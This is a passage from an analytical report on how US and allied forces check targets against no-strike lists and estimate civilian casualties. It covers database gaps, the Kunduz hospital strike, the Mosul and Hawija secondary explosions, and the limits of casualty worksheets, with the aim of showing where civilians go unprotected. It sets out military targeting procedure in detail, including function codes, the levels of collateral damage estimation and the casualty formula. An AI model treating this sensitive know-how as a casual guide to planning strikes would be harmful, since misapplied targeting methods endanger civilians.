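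Some military use therefore seems likely. A weapons store and a small command post might be enough to trigger the warning rule, but they would justify far less harm to patients than the major headquarters Israel described. Because the fighters had left, it is also debatable whether the last warning went unheeded. Israel could reply that it could not be sure they had gone without sending troops in, and that a search on foot endangers patients less than an airstrike does. That is a fair defense of the raid, but it would not help to justify bombing the wards.

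### When the evidence leaves doubt

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Under Article 52, an attacker who doubts whether a school, home, place of worship or other normally civilian object is being used for military purposes must presume that it is not.

For years the Pentagon denied that this presumption was binding on everyone. A commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts from West Point's centre for the law of war, says the 2015 Law of War Manual quoted both rules and then asserted that customary law contained no such presumption. Another post in the series quotes the Pentagon's reasoning that a presumption might encourage defenders to stop separating fighters from civilians, and that fighters without uniforms might exploit it, so civilians would be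 in more danger.

In 2023 the Pentagon changed its position. Under its revised Law of War Manual, as quoted by the Lieber Institute, decision-makers "must presume" that persons and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This presumption is the starting point for a good-faith judgement. The Pentagon also added a section on feasible precautions to verify that a target is a military objective, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

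Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. A supporter writing for the Lieber Institute welcomed it as correcting a misstatement of international law. *Lawfare* sets out the argument that the old manual already came close to stating the presumption, since it allowed attacks only on military objectives. But *Lawfare* also cites an Army legal deskbook that said the United States did not apply the presumption to objects as a matter of law. The new wording looks like a real change for schools and hospitals, at least.

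The American presumption still differs from the protocol's because it covers all objects, not only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes. But the protocol's presumption applies for as long as doubt remains, whereas the American one appears to stop applying once some information indicates a military objective. Neither text sets a probability threshold. An officer who thinks a building is 60 percent likely to be a barracks has information indicating a military objective but still has considerable doubt.

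A software label like the one in the invented example with 10,000 vehicles provides some information, but not enough to overcome the presumption. More than half of the flagged vehicles in that example were not launchers, so attacking on the label alone would mean hitting lorries more often than launchers. The presumption should hold until an analyst finds other evidence.

### Sites on military bases and changes of status

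In 2015, the same year that the manual denied a general presumption, the Joint Chiefs of Staff already applied one to protected sites on military bases. Staff must assume that a clinic, school or other protected site on a base serves its protected function unless they confirm otherwise. They must give it an outline and a record separate from the base's, and include it when they estimate the harm from an attack. The base remains a lawful target, but the commander must weigh the expected harm to people in the clinic against the advantage of hitting, for example, an ammunition store next to it.

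This rule is sensible because bases have family housing, nurseries and doctors. It also gives the analyst a useful default, since a wall around a compound doesn't show that every building inside is military. But it can protect only the sites that somebody has noticed, so it doesn't help a school that an old record lists as a barracks block.

When a site does lose its protection, the command has to change its status before anyone can approve a strike. For a school that has become a barracks, the steps are roughly as follows:

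1. Analysts add a second record to the target database, with a "hostile" function code. The original record of a school stays alongside it. If pupils still use the building, staff add a remark that it is dual-use.
2. The combatant commander, or a representative whom the commander has designated, approves the change. Nobody lower down may do so unless a higher authority says otherwise.
3. The command takes the school off the no-strike list, places it on a target list, and records the date, time and reason.

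Two exceptions allow forces to attack before the lists are updated. The first applies when intelligence confirms the site's military use and the strike is urgent, and the second when troops are taking fire from the site. Both make sense on a battlefield, where troops under fire should not have to wait for a database update. The first is easier to abuse because a commander in a hurry may be more willing to treat the intelligence as confirmed. Neither exception removes the duty to warn a hospital.

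The rules are weaker for checking whether a target has regained its protected status. Once a school has become a target, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend periodic reviews of the intelligence but do not require them. If there is no sign after 12 months that the site is being used as a school again, commands should work to remove its record as a school and leave only its record as a target, although analysts should keep the removed record under review.

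A lack of recorded signs of civilian use may only mean that nobody looked for them. Suppose a militia occupies a school but leaves after three months, and classes resume in the fourth. If no analyst checks, the building stays on the target list, and after a year the database may no longer show that it was ever a school.

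## Checking the target against lists of protected sites

Staff check each proposed target against the no-strike list, which each command keeps for its own region. The check is quick, and software can do most of it. But software compares records, so it can reliably detect a conflict with a clinic only if someone has already recorded the clinic in the right place and under the right label. The law protects a hospital whether or not it is on the list.

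The Joint Chiefs of Staff explained how US commands build these lists in a December 2015 instruction. They revised it in 2021 but have not published the new version, so outsiders can't tell which rules changed.

### How a clinic gets onto the list

The clinic near the suspected launcher would go through six steps:

1. Somebody who knows about the clinic nominates it. This could be an intelligence agency, a military unit, an ally or a diplomat. A good nomination includes the name, the coordinates and how accurate they are, the outline of the perimeter, and, if known, how many people work there and when.
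2. An analyst assigns a function code, a five-digit number for what the place does. A medical clinic is 43420 and a nursery school is 49640.
3. An analyst maps the clinic with a centre point and the corners of its boundary. The location has to be as accurate as that of a military target.
4. The organisation responsible for that kind of site verifies the code. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees this work, looks for database errors, such as two identification numbers for one clinic or coordinates that point to the middle of the city.
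5. The combatant commander is responsible for approving the list, after staff have consulted lawyers, allies and other specialists.
6. The command distributes the list, mainly through a shared database. Allies who can't connect to the database may get it by email or from a website. Commanders further down must pass it on to every level below them.

A command may list a site as protected before anyone has verified it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff call this prudent if the site is at risk. That seems right, because leaving out a clinic may get its patients killed, which is worse than the time an attacker may lose by wrongly listing a warehouse.

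Analysts can't map a whole country at once, so if a target list already exists, they look first for protected sites relevant to it. Without a target list or search area, they start with the national capital, then regional capitals, then cities of more than 250,000, 100,000 and 20,000 people, in that order, and finally everywhere else. This order is reasonable, but it leaves the list of protected sites least complete in the countryside, where an army might well hide a missile launcher. Software that searches a whole province for launchers will flag some in places where analysts have not yet looked for clinics.

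### Hospitals in one category, homes in another

The Joint Chiefs of Staff sort protected facilities into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive one, includes hospitals and clinics (military ones too), schools, universities, day care centres, orphanages, places of worship, museums, cemeteries, embassies, refugee camps, prisons and the property of aid organisations. It also includes facilities that keep astronauts safe, as well as dams, nuclear power plants and other facilities whose destruction could flood or poison an area.

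Category II contains homes, hotels, markets, stadiums, parks, theatres, banks, petrol stations, fire stations, police stations, food stores and most ordinary utilities. The categories reflect legal and political sensitivity. They are a poor guide to how many people an attack might kill, because civilians are far more likely to be in a Category II site than in an embassy.

Every no-strike list must start from a core set of function codes, nearly all of them in Category I. The core set does not include homes or markets, though a command can add other codes. Checking a launcher parked in a residential street might therefore produce no match, and an analyst would consider the families living there only when estimating the harm.

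Even a Category I site may be missing from the list, for example because a command has decided that the site has lost its protection. An officer who sees no match can't tell from that alone whether there is no school at the target, nobody recorded the school, or somebody deliberately took it off the list.

### How a correct comparison can miss a hospital

Commands compare the no-strike list with their target lists whenever any of these lists changes, to make sure that no site is wrongly on both. Staff must also check each target they find during operations against the no-strike list, and must check every target against the latest version before an attack. They can display the list on a map, which helps when there is little time.

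Checking a target against these lists can miss a hospital even when the process works as designed. The simplest reason is that nobody added the hospital to a list. Wars constantly create new protected sites, such as when doctors set up a ward in a basement or families move into an empty college.

A wrong function code has the same effect as a missing site. Staff generate the basic list by searching the database for certain function codes, and those for civilian schools and colleges begin with 496. If the record for the college in the former brigade headquarters still has its military code, the search will skip it. Comparing the lists will then show no conflict, because the building's only record is the military one.

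A site can also have the right code but be recorded only as a point on the map. Imagine a hospital compound 300 metres long and 200 metres wide, recorded as one coordinate at its centre. Its corners are 180 metres from that point. If the target were a ward at the far end, a program that searches for protected sites within 100 metres would not find the hospital. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described an accurate outline as the ideal, and by 2015 they had made outlining sites part of the work. But they still require the list to include only an identification number, a code, a name, a coordinate and a note of how the coordinate was derived, so the outline may be in another file.

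The coordinate can be wrong too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that positions taken from some coarser imagery, including images with five-metre pixels, are not accurate enough for automated harm-estimation tools. Analysts should use such positions only to start looking for the site in better images.

### The database behind the lists

US commands must keep their no-strike lists in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency runs. The MIDB also holds the records that analysts use to develop targets. Keeping both in one database makes them easy to compare, but a single outdated record can make both the target information and the no-strike list wrong.

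*Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described MIDB as more than 20 years old, short of storage, and heavily dependent on manual updates. The database connected to hundreds of other military systems, so an outdated entry could spread to many of them.

Updating records by hand takes a long time. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* describes two such efforts, based on accounts from former intelligence officials and others. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for places like Syria, which had been a low priority, turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to fix it. In 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, the agencies set out to update several thousand targets there, and the critical ones took more than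 a year.

DIA began work on a replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), in 2018. MARS is supposed to take in far more data, including publicly available information, and to automate much of the updating. That could help with protected sites in particular, because a school often has a website, a sign outside and a place on commercial maps years before an intelligence analyst notices it.

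The completion date for DIA's replacement for MIDB has slipped. In November 2023, DIA's director expected it to be fully operational in 2025 (ClearanceJobs, *DIA ramps up new database on foreign military capabilities*, 2023). A year later, the agency expected this in 2026 (Defense One, *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late*, 2024). The programme's head later gave a target of early 2026, after which DIA would retire MIDB (Defense Daily, *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*).

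In mid-2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that the full move from MIDB to MARS was years behind schedule and that both systems were in use. Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 still made MIDB the national database for all target lists and no-strike lists. So whatever the Joint Chiefs changed in 2021 did not include moving the lists to a better database.

The delay matters more because DIA had decided not to pay for any significant upgrade to MIDB in the meantime, and commands have to keep relying on MIDB until MARS is ready.

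Under the MIDB rules, only certain organisations may create or change records on a given subject. DIA intended to let anyone in defence intelligence do so in MARS, and GAO found it unclear how the agency would check those changes promptly. Wider access could let an analyst who spots a playground correct the record the same day, instead of leaving a note in a separate tool, as happened with the school in Minab. It could also let an analyst who mistakes a boarding school for a barracks add that error to the record just as easily.

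GAO was also concerned about the automation because, in 2020, the technology for validating the algorithms in a way analysts could understand was immature. AI has improved a lot since then, so this may be less of an obstacle now. Poor connections could be harder to overcome. MARS is web-based and needs more bandwidth than MIDB, and some users, especially those close to the fighting, said they might not have enough.

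GAO made one formal recommendation, that DIA properly plan how to consult the people who would use MARS. DIA issued such a plan in June 2021, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented. The plan did nothing directly about the age of the records.

### New pictures and old records

Under one US rule, commands should ensure before a strike that the imagery behind a harm estimate is no more than 90 days old. The joint force commander, or a formally designated representative, may extend this limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change among the protected sites nearby. The 2009 version of the rule, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had the same two limits but did not specify who had to approve the extension.

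The 90-day rule is more useful for buildings than for people, because buildings change more slowly. People fleeing a bombardment can fill a school in an afternoon, and a picture from two months earlier will not show them.

A larger gap in the rule is that its limits do not set a standard for refreshing database records, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff explain in a footnote. A command can therefore satisfy the rule with a month-old picture and a ten-year-old target record. A careful harm analyst might notice from the new picture that the site recorded as a barracks has a football pitch and a painted wall, but identifying the target is not the analyst's main job.

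### How aid organisations report their locations

People inside a clinic are the best source for the list because they know the building is a clinic. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say organisations outside the Pentagon play a key role in identifying protected sites. The Joint Chiefs tell commands to seek this information actively and to expect some of it by fax, phone, email or personal visit. Whoever receives the information then has to get it into the database, because most aid workers don't have access to the database themselves.

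In several wars, aid groups have given the coordinates of their buildings and the details of planned journeys to the United Nations Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs, which has passed them to the armed forces involved. This process is usually called humanitarian notification or deconfliction. Other organisations contact the military directly.

Notification is voluntary, and some medical workers in Syria feared that giving out their coordinates would help an air force find them. Several sites on the UN's list were later hit. An aid group also has no reliable way to learn what happens to its message. An official may acknowledge the email without anyone adding the clinic to the list, or the list may be correct but never reach the aircraft.

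### Kunduz, 2015

A protected site can be struck even when it is listed correctly. On 3 October 2015 a US gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that was on the no-strike list at the correct coordinates. No AI system had flagged the building.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders, ran the hospital, a trauma centre. The Taliban attacked Kunduz, a city of 300,000, on the night of 27 September and held its key points by the following evening. US special forces and Afghan troops then fought their way back in and set up a defensive position in the police chief's compound. As conditions got worse, MSF gave several US and Afghan commands the locations of its buildings, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). MSF's internal review of November 2015 gives the date as 29 September.

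On the night of the strike the hospital had 105 patients. MSF estimated that about 20 were wounded Taliban fighters and three or four were government soldiers. The hospital did not lose its protection by treating them. Generators kept the lights on, so it was one of the brightest buildings in the city.

The intended target was a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres away. An AC-130U, a large aircraft that circles its target and fires from the side, was there to support the Afghan and American troops. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, said at a press conference that November that the crew had taken off early without a full briefing and that the aircraft's data link had failed. He said a suspected missile threat then pushed the aircraft off its normal flight path, and when the crew entered the target's coordinates, the sensors pointed at an open field.

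The crew therefore looked for a nearby building that fitted the verbal description, and found the hospital. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that the hospital generally matched the description. The sensors later pointed at the right building, but after speaking with the controller on the ground, the crew turned the weapons back to the hospital.

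The aircrew watched the hospital and the people around it for 68 minutes before firing, but they had no ready access to the no-strike database. According to Campbell, about a minute before opening fire they sent the target's coordinates, which were the hospital's, to their headquarters at Bagram airfield. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice the match.

A lack of time does not easily explain this. One minute gives a person very little time to search a list, but a program could do it in a fraction of a second. The crew also had more than an hour to send the coordinates, and anyone who compared them with the list in that time would have found an MSF hospital.

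The gunship began firing at about 2:08 a.m. At about 2:19, MSF started telling US officials that its hospital was under attack. The message passed through several levels of command while people tried to work out who was shooting, and the ground commander stopped the strike at about 2:38. U.S. Central Command later judged that several US personnel took inadequate steps in that period. The gunship fired 211 rounds in just over 30 minutes, although MSF's review put the length of the attack at about an hour.

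The US investigators counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. In 2016, Doctors Without Borders (MSF) put the toll at 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. The US government relied mainly on MSF for these figures and did not verify them independently.

The two sides also disagreed over whether the crew should have recognised the hospital. US investigators said it had no internationally recognised emblem, such as a red cross, that was readily visible from the air at night. MSF said there were flags on the roof. Both accounts may be accurate, because a flag that is obvious in daylight can be invisible to a night camera. The list exists partly so that crews do not have to identify hospitals from the air at night. Engineers are now working on a digital emblem that machines could read.

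Campbell concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. He did not call the strike a war crime because, he said, the term typically applies to intentional acts. Sixteen service members faced possible disciplinary action, and the penalties included reprimands and removal from command. MSF called for an independent international inquiry, which never took place.

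U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) describes several changes made after the strike, including extra training for more than 9,000 people, a check of the coordinates of MSF sites and similar ones in Afghanistan, and a direct line between MSF and the US command centre. The military also began loading the no-strike database onto aircraft before take-off. Campbell recommended a written procedure for using the list and for deciding which intelligence system each headquarters should rely on.

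Loading the database before take-off deals with the failed data link, but it may not have been enough in Kunduz. The crew believed they were aiming at a Taliban-held building, which would not have matched anything on the list. To discover their mistake, they would have had to check the place where the guns were pointing. Software could do this automatically by comparing the aim point with the list just before the crew fires. The copy on board would also lack any changes made to the list after its last update before take-off.

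### World Central Kitchen, 2024

Notification is even harder for vehicles. On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones hit three cars in Gaza that belonged to the food charity World Central Kitchen, killing seven aid workers. The charity had coordinated its movements with the Israeli military. According to the military, a drone team wrongly thought it had seen a gunman get into one of the cars. Some of those involved had not read messages explaining that the staff would leave a warehouse by car, and the drone's camera could not pick out the charity's logos on the roofs at night. The military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three others.

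A no-strike list of buildings could not have prevented this. The details of a journey may be only hours old, and they have to reach the people watching that stretch of road before the cars arrive. Someone in the drone unit then has to recognise the three cars on the screen as the ones in the message.

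## Measuring distance and estimating civilian casualties

Once staff know which protected sites lie near a target, an analyst has to work out whether the weapon could harm the people in them. The US method, collateral damage estimation, starts by comparing the target's distance from the nearest civilian or protected object with the weapon's collateral effects radius. Within that radius, the weapon poses more than an accepted risk to people or buildings. If the radius is shorter than the distance, the estimate is "low". If it is longer, the estimate is "high", and the analyst moves on to a more detailed level of analysis.

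The outline below follows the 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026), for the course that US analysts take, cites a newer edition, from July 2024. But the course covers the same five levels under almost the same names, so the outline probably still holds even if some details have changed.

### The radius and the error inside it

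Take the suspected launcher behind the warehouse, with the clinic 200 metres away. If the radius for the chosen bomb is 180 metres, the estimate is low. If it is 220 metres, the estimate is high. (These radii and all the others in this section are invented, because the military keeps the real tables on a classified network.)

The analyst measures from the aim point for a vehicle, but can measure from the edge of the outline for a building or a base. The choice matters for large targets. If a depot is 100 metres wide, measuring from its centre instead of its nearest wall adds 50 metres to the distance to a clinic.

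The radius covers the reach of the explosion and also the chance that the weapon lands in the wrong place. Delivery error is how far the weapon may land from its aim point, and location error is how far the recorded coordinates may be from the real target. Each is the radius of a circle that should contain the true result nine times out of ten. The Joint Chiefs of Staff combine them like this:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

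With a delivery error of 8 metres and a location error of 6 metres, the total error is √(64 + 36) = √100 = 10 metres. Adding the two would give 14 metres, which is too high if the errors are unrelated, because they will seldom both be large and in the same direction. Reducing the larger error has more effect on the total. Halving the delivery error brings it down to 7.2 metres, while halving the location error brings it down only to 8.5 metres.

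The formula allows for uncertainty about where an object is but not about what it is. A hospital mistaken for a headquarters can have coordinates accurate to a metre. In Kunduz, the gunship's crew fired at a building 400 metres from the intended one, and no realistic error allowance would have covered that distance.

A joint technical group produces the tables of radii every year from data on weapons' effects and rounds the values up. DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report from the Pentagon's operational testing office, states that the group's tools and data supported more than 500 strike packages in fiscal 2025.

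### The five levels

The analyst starts with a very cautious radius and refines it only if something civilian lies inside.

| Level | What the analyst uses | Accepted risk | What "low" permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One radius for nearly all conventional US weapons | Under 10% chance of serious wounds | Nearly any conventional weapon |
| 2 | The largest radius for guided weapons | Under 10% chance of serious wounds | Most guided weapons of the type assessed |
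| 3 | The radius for a particular warhead and fuse setting | Under 10% chance of serious wounds | That warhead, used as assessed |
| 4 | The radius for a particular warhead against nearby types of building | Under 1% structural damage | That warhead, with tighter restrictions |
| 5 | An estimate of civilian casualties | The casualty threshold for the operation | An attack within the threshold, sometimes only at certain hours |

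Suppose the level 1 radius for the launcher is 900 metres. The clinic is inside it, so the estimate is high. The level 2 radius is 400 metres, which still includes the clinic, so the estimate is high again. At level 3, the analyst looks up the bomb that the planners want to use and finds a radius of 250 metres, which also includes the clinic. A smaller bomb has a radius of 120 metres, which leaves the clinic outside. If that bomb can destroy the launcher, the analyst can record "3 low" and stop.

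Each level tends to add restrictions, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that these can make the mission more likely to fail or put the crew in more danger. For example, a small bomb may only damage the launcher, so another aircraft has to go back. The analyst is therefore supposed to work with the specialist who chooses the weapon.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call Level 1 the most important and complex step. It includes drawing a large circle around the target, confirming the target's identification and status, and searching the circle for civilians and protected sites. Buildings of any size count unless they are clearly uninhabitable, such as animal pens or houses without roofs.

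The analyst also looks for anything that could release a toxic cloud, a flood or an uncontrollable fire. Refineries, paper mills and fertiliser plants can all release toxic clouds. If the warehouse beside the launcher held pesticide and no choice of weapon would keep it safe, another agency would model the cloud, and the analyst would add the casualties to the level 5 estimate. If the weapon's effects could be kept away from the warehouse, the modelling would be optional, but the commander would still have to be warned about what a stray bomb might do.

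### How much risk "low" allows

The first three levels define the accepted risk for a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a light summer uniform. Beyond the radius, this person should have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. The instruction's summary of these thresholds includes none for children.

Suppose 20 people are standing at the near edge of an open-air market, just outside the radius. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of a serious wound, the expected number of people seriously wounded is two, and the chance of at least one is 88 percent. The estimate would still be "low", and nobody would have to calculate a number of casualties. The true risk would usually be smaller, because the radius already allows for a bomb that lands too close and the tables round it up, but a "low" estimate doesn't mean that no civilian will be hurt.

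At Level 4, the accepted risk of 1 percent refers to blast damage to buildings, so it can't be compared directly with the 10 percent figure. The instruction describes it both as less than 1 percent structural damage and as less than a 1 percent chance of such damage. The reasoning is that civilians will be indoors, where walls give some protection from fragments, so the main danger is a collapsing building. The weapon must also explode in a way that contains most of its fragments.

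These methods let planners attack closer to civilians, as long as the assumptions hold. The analyst has to judge how strong the nearby buildings are, often from overhead images, or use an average value for unknown structures. The methods are also weak at accounting for debris thrown by the blast. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that nobody had characterised its effects, even though it had proved a significant hazard to civilians in operations.

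A separate rule gives people outdoors some protection. If a known outdoor site such as a market or playground lies inside the level 3 radius, the analyst must go on to level 5 regardless of the level 4 result for the buildings.

### The casualty estimate for a school

At level 5 the analyst estimates how many civilians an attack would kill or injure, instead of checking whether any are within reach. Some targets always go to this level, including dual-use targets and those where the enemy is holding civilians as human shields.

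The analyst fills in one line of a worksheet for each building or outdoor area that the weapon could affect:

1. Multiply length by width by the number of floors to get the total floor area in square feet.
2. Estimate what fraction of the building is inside the radius, to the nearest 5 percent, and multiply by it to get the affected area.
3. Look up how many people per 1,000 square feet a building of that kind normally holds by day, by night and during special events.
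4. Choose a casualty factor of 1.0 or 0.25.
5. Multiply the results together.

casualties = (affected area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The analyst then adds up the lines for each time of day, adds any human shields and any casualties from toxic clouds or floods, and rounds up to a whole number.

The factor is 0.25 when only the outer half of the radius touches an occupied building. It is 1.0 when any part of the building is in the inner half, and also for people outdoors.

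For example, a two-storey school stands near a target. Each floor measures 100 by 60 feet, so the total floor area is 12,000 square feet. The whole school is in the outer half of the radius. The table gives 10 people per 1,000 square feet by day, or 120 people in the building, and none at night. The estimate is therefore 12 × 10 × 0.25 = 30 casualties by day and zero at night.

| Change to the invented example | By day | At night |
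|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 0 |
| Only half the school is inside the radius | 15 | 0 |
| One corner of the school is in the inner half | 120 | 0 |
| Displaced families live there, and the analyst knows it | 30 | 30 |
| The school itself is the target, recorded as dual-use | 120 | 0 |
| The record describes the school as a barracks | 0 | 0 |

Because there is no casualty factor between 0.25 and 1.0, moving the aim point by a metre can raise the casualty estimate from 30 to 120. The number of pupils in danger hardly changes over that distance, so the estimate is best treated as approximate.

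The row for the barracks is the most worrying. Analysts use the worksheet to count civilians, and a barracks is supposed to contain soldiers. If the supposed barracks is next to the target, the analyst has no reason to list it, and if it is the target, the analyst won't treat it as dual-use, so it gets no line in either case. With no other civilian buildings nearby, the estimate could come out as "low" at level 1, and nobody would estimate casualties even though 120 people were in the building.

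The figures for people per 1,000 square feet are also estimates. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces them with statistics and machine learning. Its news item *Population* (2016) describes how researchers studied hospitals in countries with good records to improve the models for countries without them. This is sensible when no better data is available, but a typical hospital is a poor guide to one that is overcrowded after a week of shelling. Commands can replace the table's figure with current intelligence, including a record of who uses the building and when.

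At level 5, "low" instead means that the total expected casualties do not exceed the threshold in the rules of engagement. If the threshold were 10, a daytime attack near the school, with 30 expected casualties, would be "high". A night attack would be "low", and the analyst would add the words "night attack only". If the threshold were 30, the daytime attack would also be "low". A commander who hears only "5 low" should therefore ask for the number of expected casualties.

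### Passers-by, malfunctions and secondary explosions

The estimate should include predictable crowds, such as those at a parade or football match, but it leaves out people whose presence staff can't predict, such as pedestrians and drivers on a nearby road. For a strike beside a busy road, it may leave out most of the people at risk, so someone still has to look at the road just before the attack.

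The method also assumes that weapons work as designed and that crews deliver them as planned. A bomb that loses its guidance can land well outside the radius. The tables assume rolling terrain and soft soil, so the true radius on flat, open ground can be significantly longer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude live-fire training from the method because the method accepts more risk than is allowed in training.

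Secondary explosions, which happen when a weapon sets off explosives or fuel at the target, are the most serious exclusion. On 17 March 2017, the US-led coalition bombed a building in western Mosul, Iraq, to kill two snipers. According to WLRN (2017), the officers who approved the strike chose a 500-pound bomb with a delayed fuse because they believed it would kill the snipers and minimise collateral damage. The bomb contained 192 pounds of explosive. Coalition investigators concluded that it set off explosives that Islamic State had put in the building, and 105 civilians died. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ISIS Explosives Contributed to 105 Civilian Deaths in March Airstrike* adds that neither the coalition nor the Iraqi forces knew that 137 civilians were sheltering on the lower floors. A better formula would hardly have helped without an accurate count of the people inside.

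On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, because of the explosives inside. A US general had approved the target. The Intercept (2022) reports that the factory held more than 18,000 kilograms of explosive material. The US had estimated that only one civilian structure, a shed, was likely to be affected. A later study by two civil society groups and Utrecht University found that the strike and the explosions that followed killed at least 85 civilians and damaged about 6,000 homes. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government puts the toll at no fewer than 70 civilian victims.

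Afterwards, Central Command's chief of targets defended the estimate as "perfectly accurate" because the method did not account for secondary explosions. He also wrote that his staff had spent hours reworking the target to make the estimate "executable". The published emails don't show whether the staff were searching diligently for a weapon that would spare the neighbours, as the method requires, or adjusting the inputs until they got permission to strike.

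His main argument was that no one can predict secondary explosions with any accuracy. Sarah Holewinski Yager, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that planners can know that explosives are present and roughly how large the blast might be. For a bomb factory, she seems to be right. As a rule of thumb, the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the weight of explosive. If 18,000 kilograms went off at once, the damage would reach about six times as far as damage from the bomb used in Mosul. This calculation is crude, but planners would have seen from it that an explosion could damage far more than one shed.

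In the US method, specialists already model toxic clouds and floods, and analysts add the results to the casualty total. They could presumably do something similar for known stores of explosives. But in December 2015, six months after the Hawija strike, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that nobody could consistently measure or predict secondary explosions, and told commanders to consider the additional risk.

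Just Security reports that a Dutch inquiry, the Sorgdrager Commission, found that besides the exclusion, poor US intelligence, which the Dutch were unable to review, had also played a major role in Hawija.

### Estimates in the field and moving targets

Aircrews and soldiers who make field estimates, the quicker and usually spoken kind, normally can't use level 4.

Suppose a clinic is 90 metres from the launcher, and the smallest suitable bomb has a radius of 120 metres at level 3 and 40 metres at level 4. A certified analyst in an operations centre could reach "4 low". The soldier in the field would have to stop at "3 high", then presumably find another weapon, wait, or ask the operations centre for help. This restriction is good because level 4 requires judging the strength of walls, which is hard to do under fire. But the comparison also depends on the 90 metres, which the soldier may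 have judged by eye.

Moving targets are harder to assess because the distance that matters is the one when the weapon explodes. A lorry travelling at 15 metres a second will go 450 metres in the 30 seconds a weapon takes to arrive, and could by then be right outside a clinic. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest drawing the radius around the civilian buildings along the route instead of around the lorry. A strike would be rated "low" on any stretch of road outside all the circles, and planners can mark these stretches on a map before the lorry gets there.

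### The French version

France uses the same five levels. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French armed forces' doctrine centre (CICDE), describes the French method as fully interoperable with those of the United States and NATO.

The French are clearer about who chooses the risk. The defence staff sets it for each theatre of operations, at 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, for example, and each level from 1 to 4 adds restrictions to keep it the same. For the 20 people at the edge of the market, a limit of 1 percent would mean an expected 0.2 serious injuries or deaths, instead of two at 10 percent. In the published US instruction, the limit is 10 percent for the first three levels, but level 4 is based on structural damage instead of wounds, so a commander can't easily tell whether the danger to people has stayed the same.

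French doctrine also ties each level to a rank of decision-maker, with more senior officers approving attacks that need more detailed analysis. At level 5, CICDE says, the approving officer must be well aware that the risk is no longer constant and that the attack will cause collateral damage.

The United States and France may count some crowds differently. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff treat voluntary human shields as taking part in the fighting and leave them out of the estimate. France also leaves out voluntary shields who take a direct part in hostilities, but it counts civilians who merely gather somewhere to discourage an attack. Both countries count people the enemy uses as shields against their will. Neither country's method can account for civilians who appear unexpectedly.

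### Forty hours of training

Analysts in the United States qualify through a five-day course of about 40 hours, including 18.5 hours of lectures and 12 hours of practical exercises. The Joint Targeting School admits at most 30 students at a time. Students take a 90-minute practical exam, or 105 minutes if they use a calculator instead of an electronic worksheet, and a one-hour written exam. They must score at least 80 percent on both. Anyone who fails either exam must repeat the course before trying again. NATO, France, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands have schools that teach the same material.

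The standard is reasonably strict, but its 80 percent pass mark allows one wrong answer in five. Under the 2015 rules, new graduates can't work alone until their unit has seen them make accurate estimates under a certified analyst's supervision. Those supporting a combatant command must also learn its rules of engagement first. Analysts who go a year without making an estimate must recertify.

The course spends one hour on the no-strike process and three on casualty estimates. Another hour covers software that automates the method, but it comes after the exams and isn't tested because some schools lack the software. The course in the 2009 Joint Staff briefing was the same length, 40 hours, but spent four on automation and eight on practical exercises. Learning to do the calculations by hand should help analysts notice when a program gives an absurd answer. It is less useful for learning how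 a particular program goes wrong, which analysts have to learn in their units.

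## Finding out whether civilians and children are present

An analyst may know that a school stands 150 metres from a target but not whether anyone is in it. At midnight it may be empty, or displaced families may be asleep in the classrooms. A lawful target can also contain civilians. A militia's command post may have a cook in the kitchen and the commander's children upstairs, and no list of protected sites will include them. Somebody therefore has to find out who is in and around the target, and this can change within minutes.

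### Six sources and whom they miss

| Source | What it can show | Whom it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Population tables | How many people a typical building of that kind holds | Anyone who makes the building untypical, such as displaced families |
| Pattern of life | Regular habits, such as when lessons start | People who stay indoors or arrive after observation ends |
| Live video | Who is outdoors now | People indoors, under cover or outside the camera's view |
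| Intercepted communications | That a particular person is probably there | Anyone who isn't talking, which includes most small children |
| Phone locations | Roughly how many people remain in an area | Households with no phone, no power or no signal |
| People on the ground | Who lives in a house, perhaps by name | Anyone who arrived since they last looked |

Several of these sources miss the same people. A baby asleep indoors doesn't appear on video, makes no calls and carries no phone. If an analyst finds no civilians in any of the three sources, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A neighbour would know about the baby but may have no way to tell the attacker, or may be afraid to.

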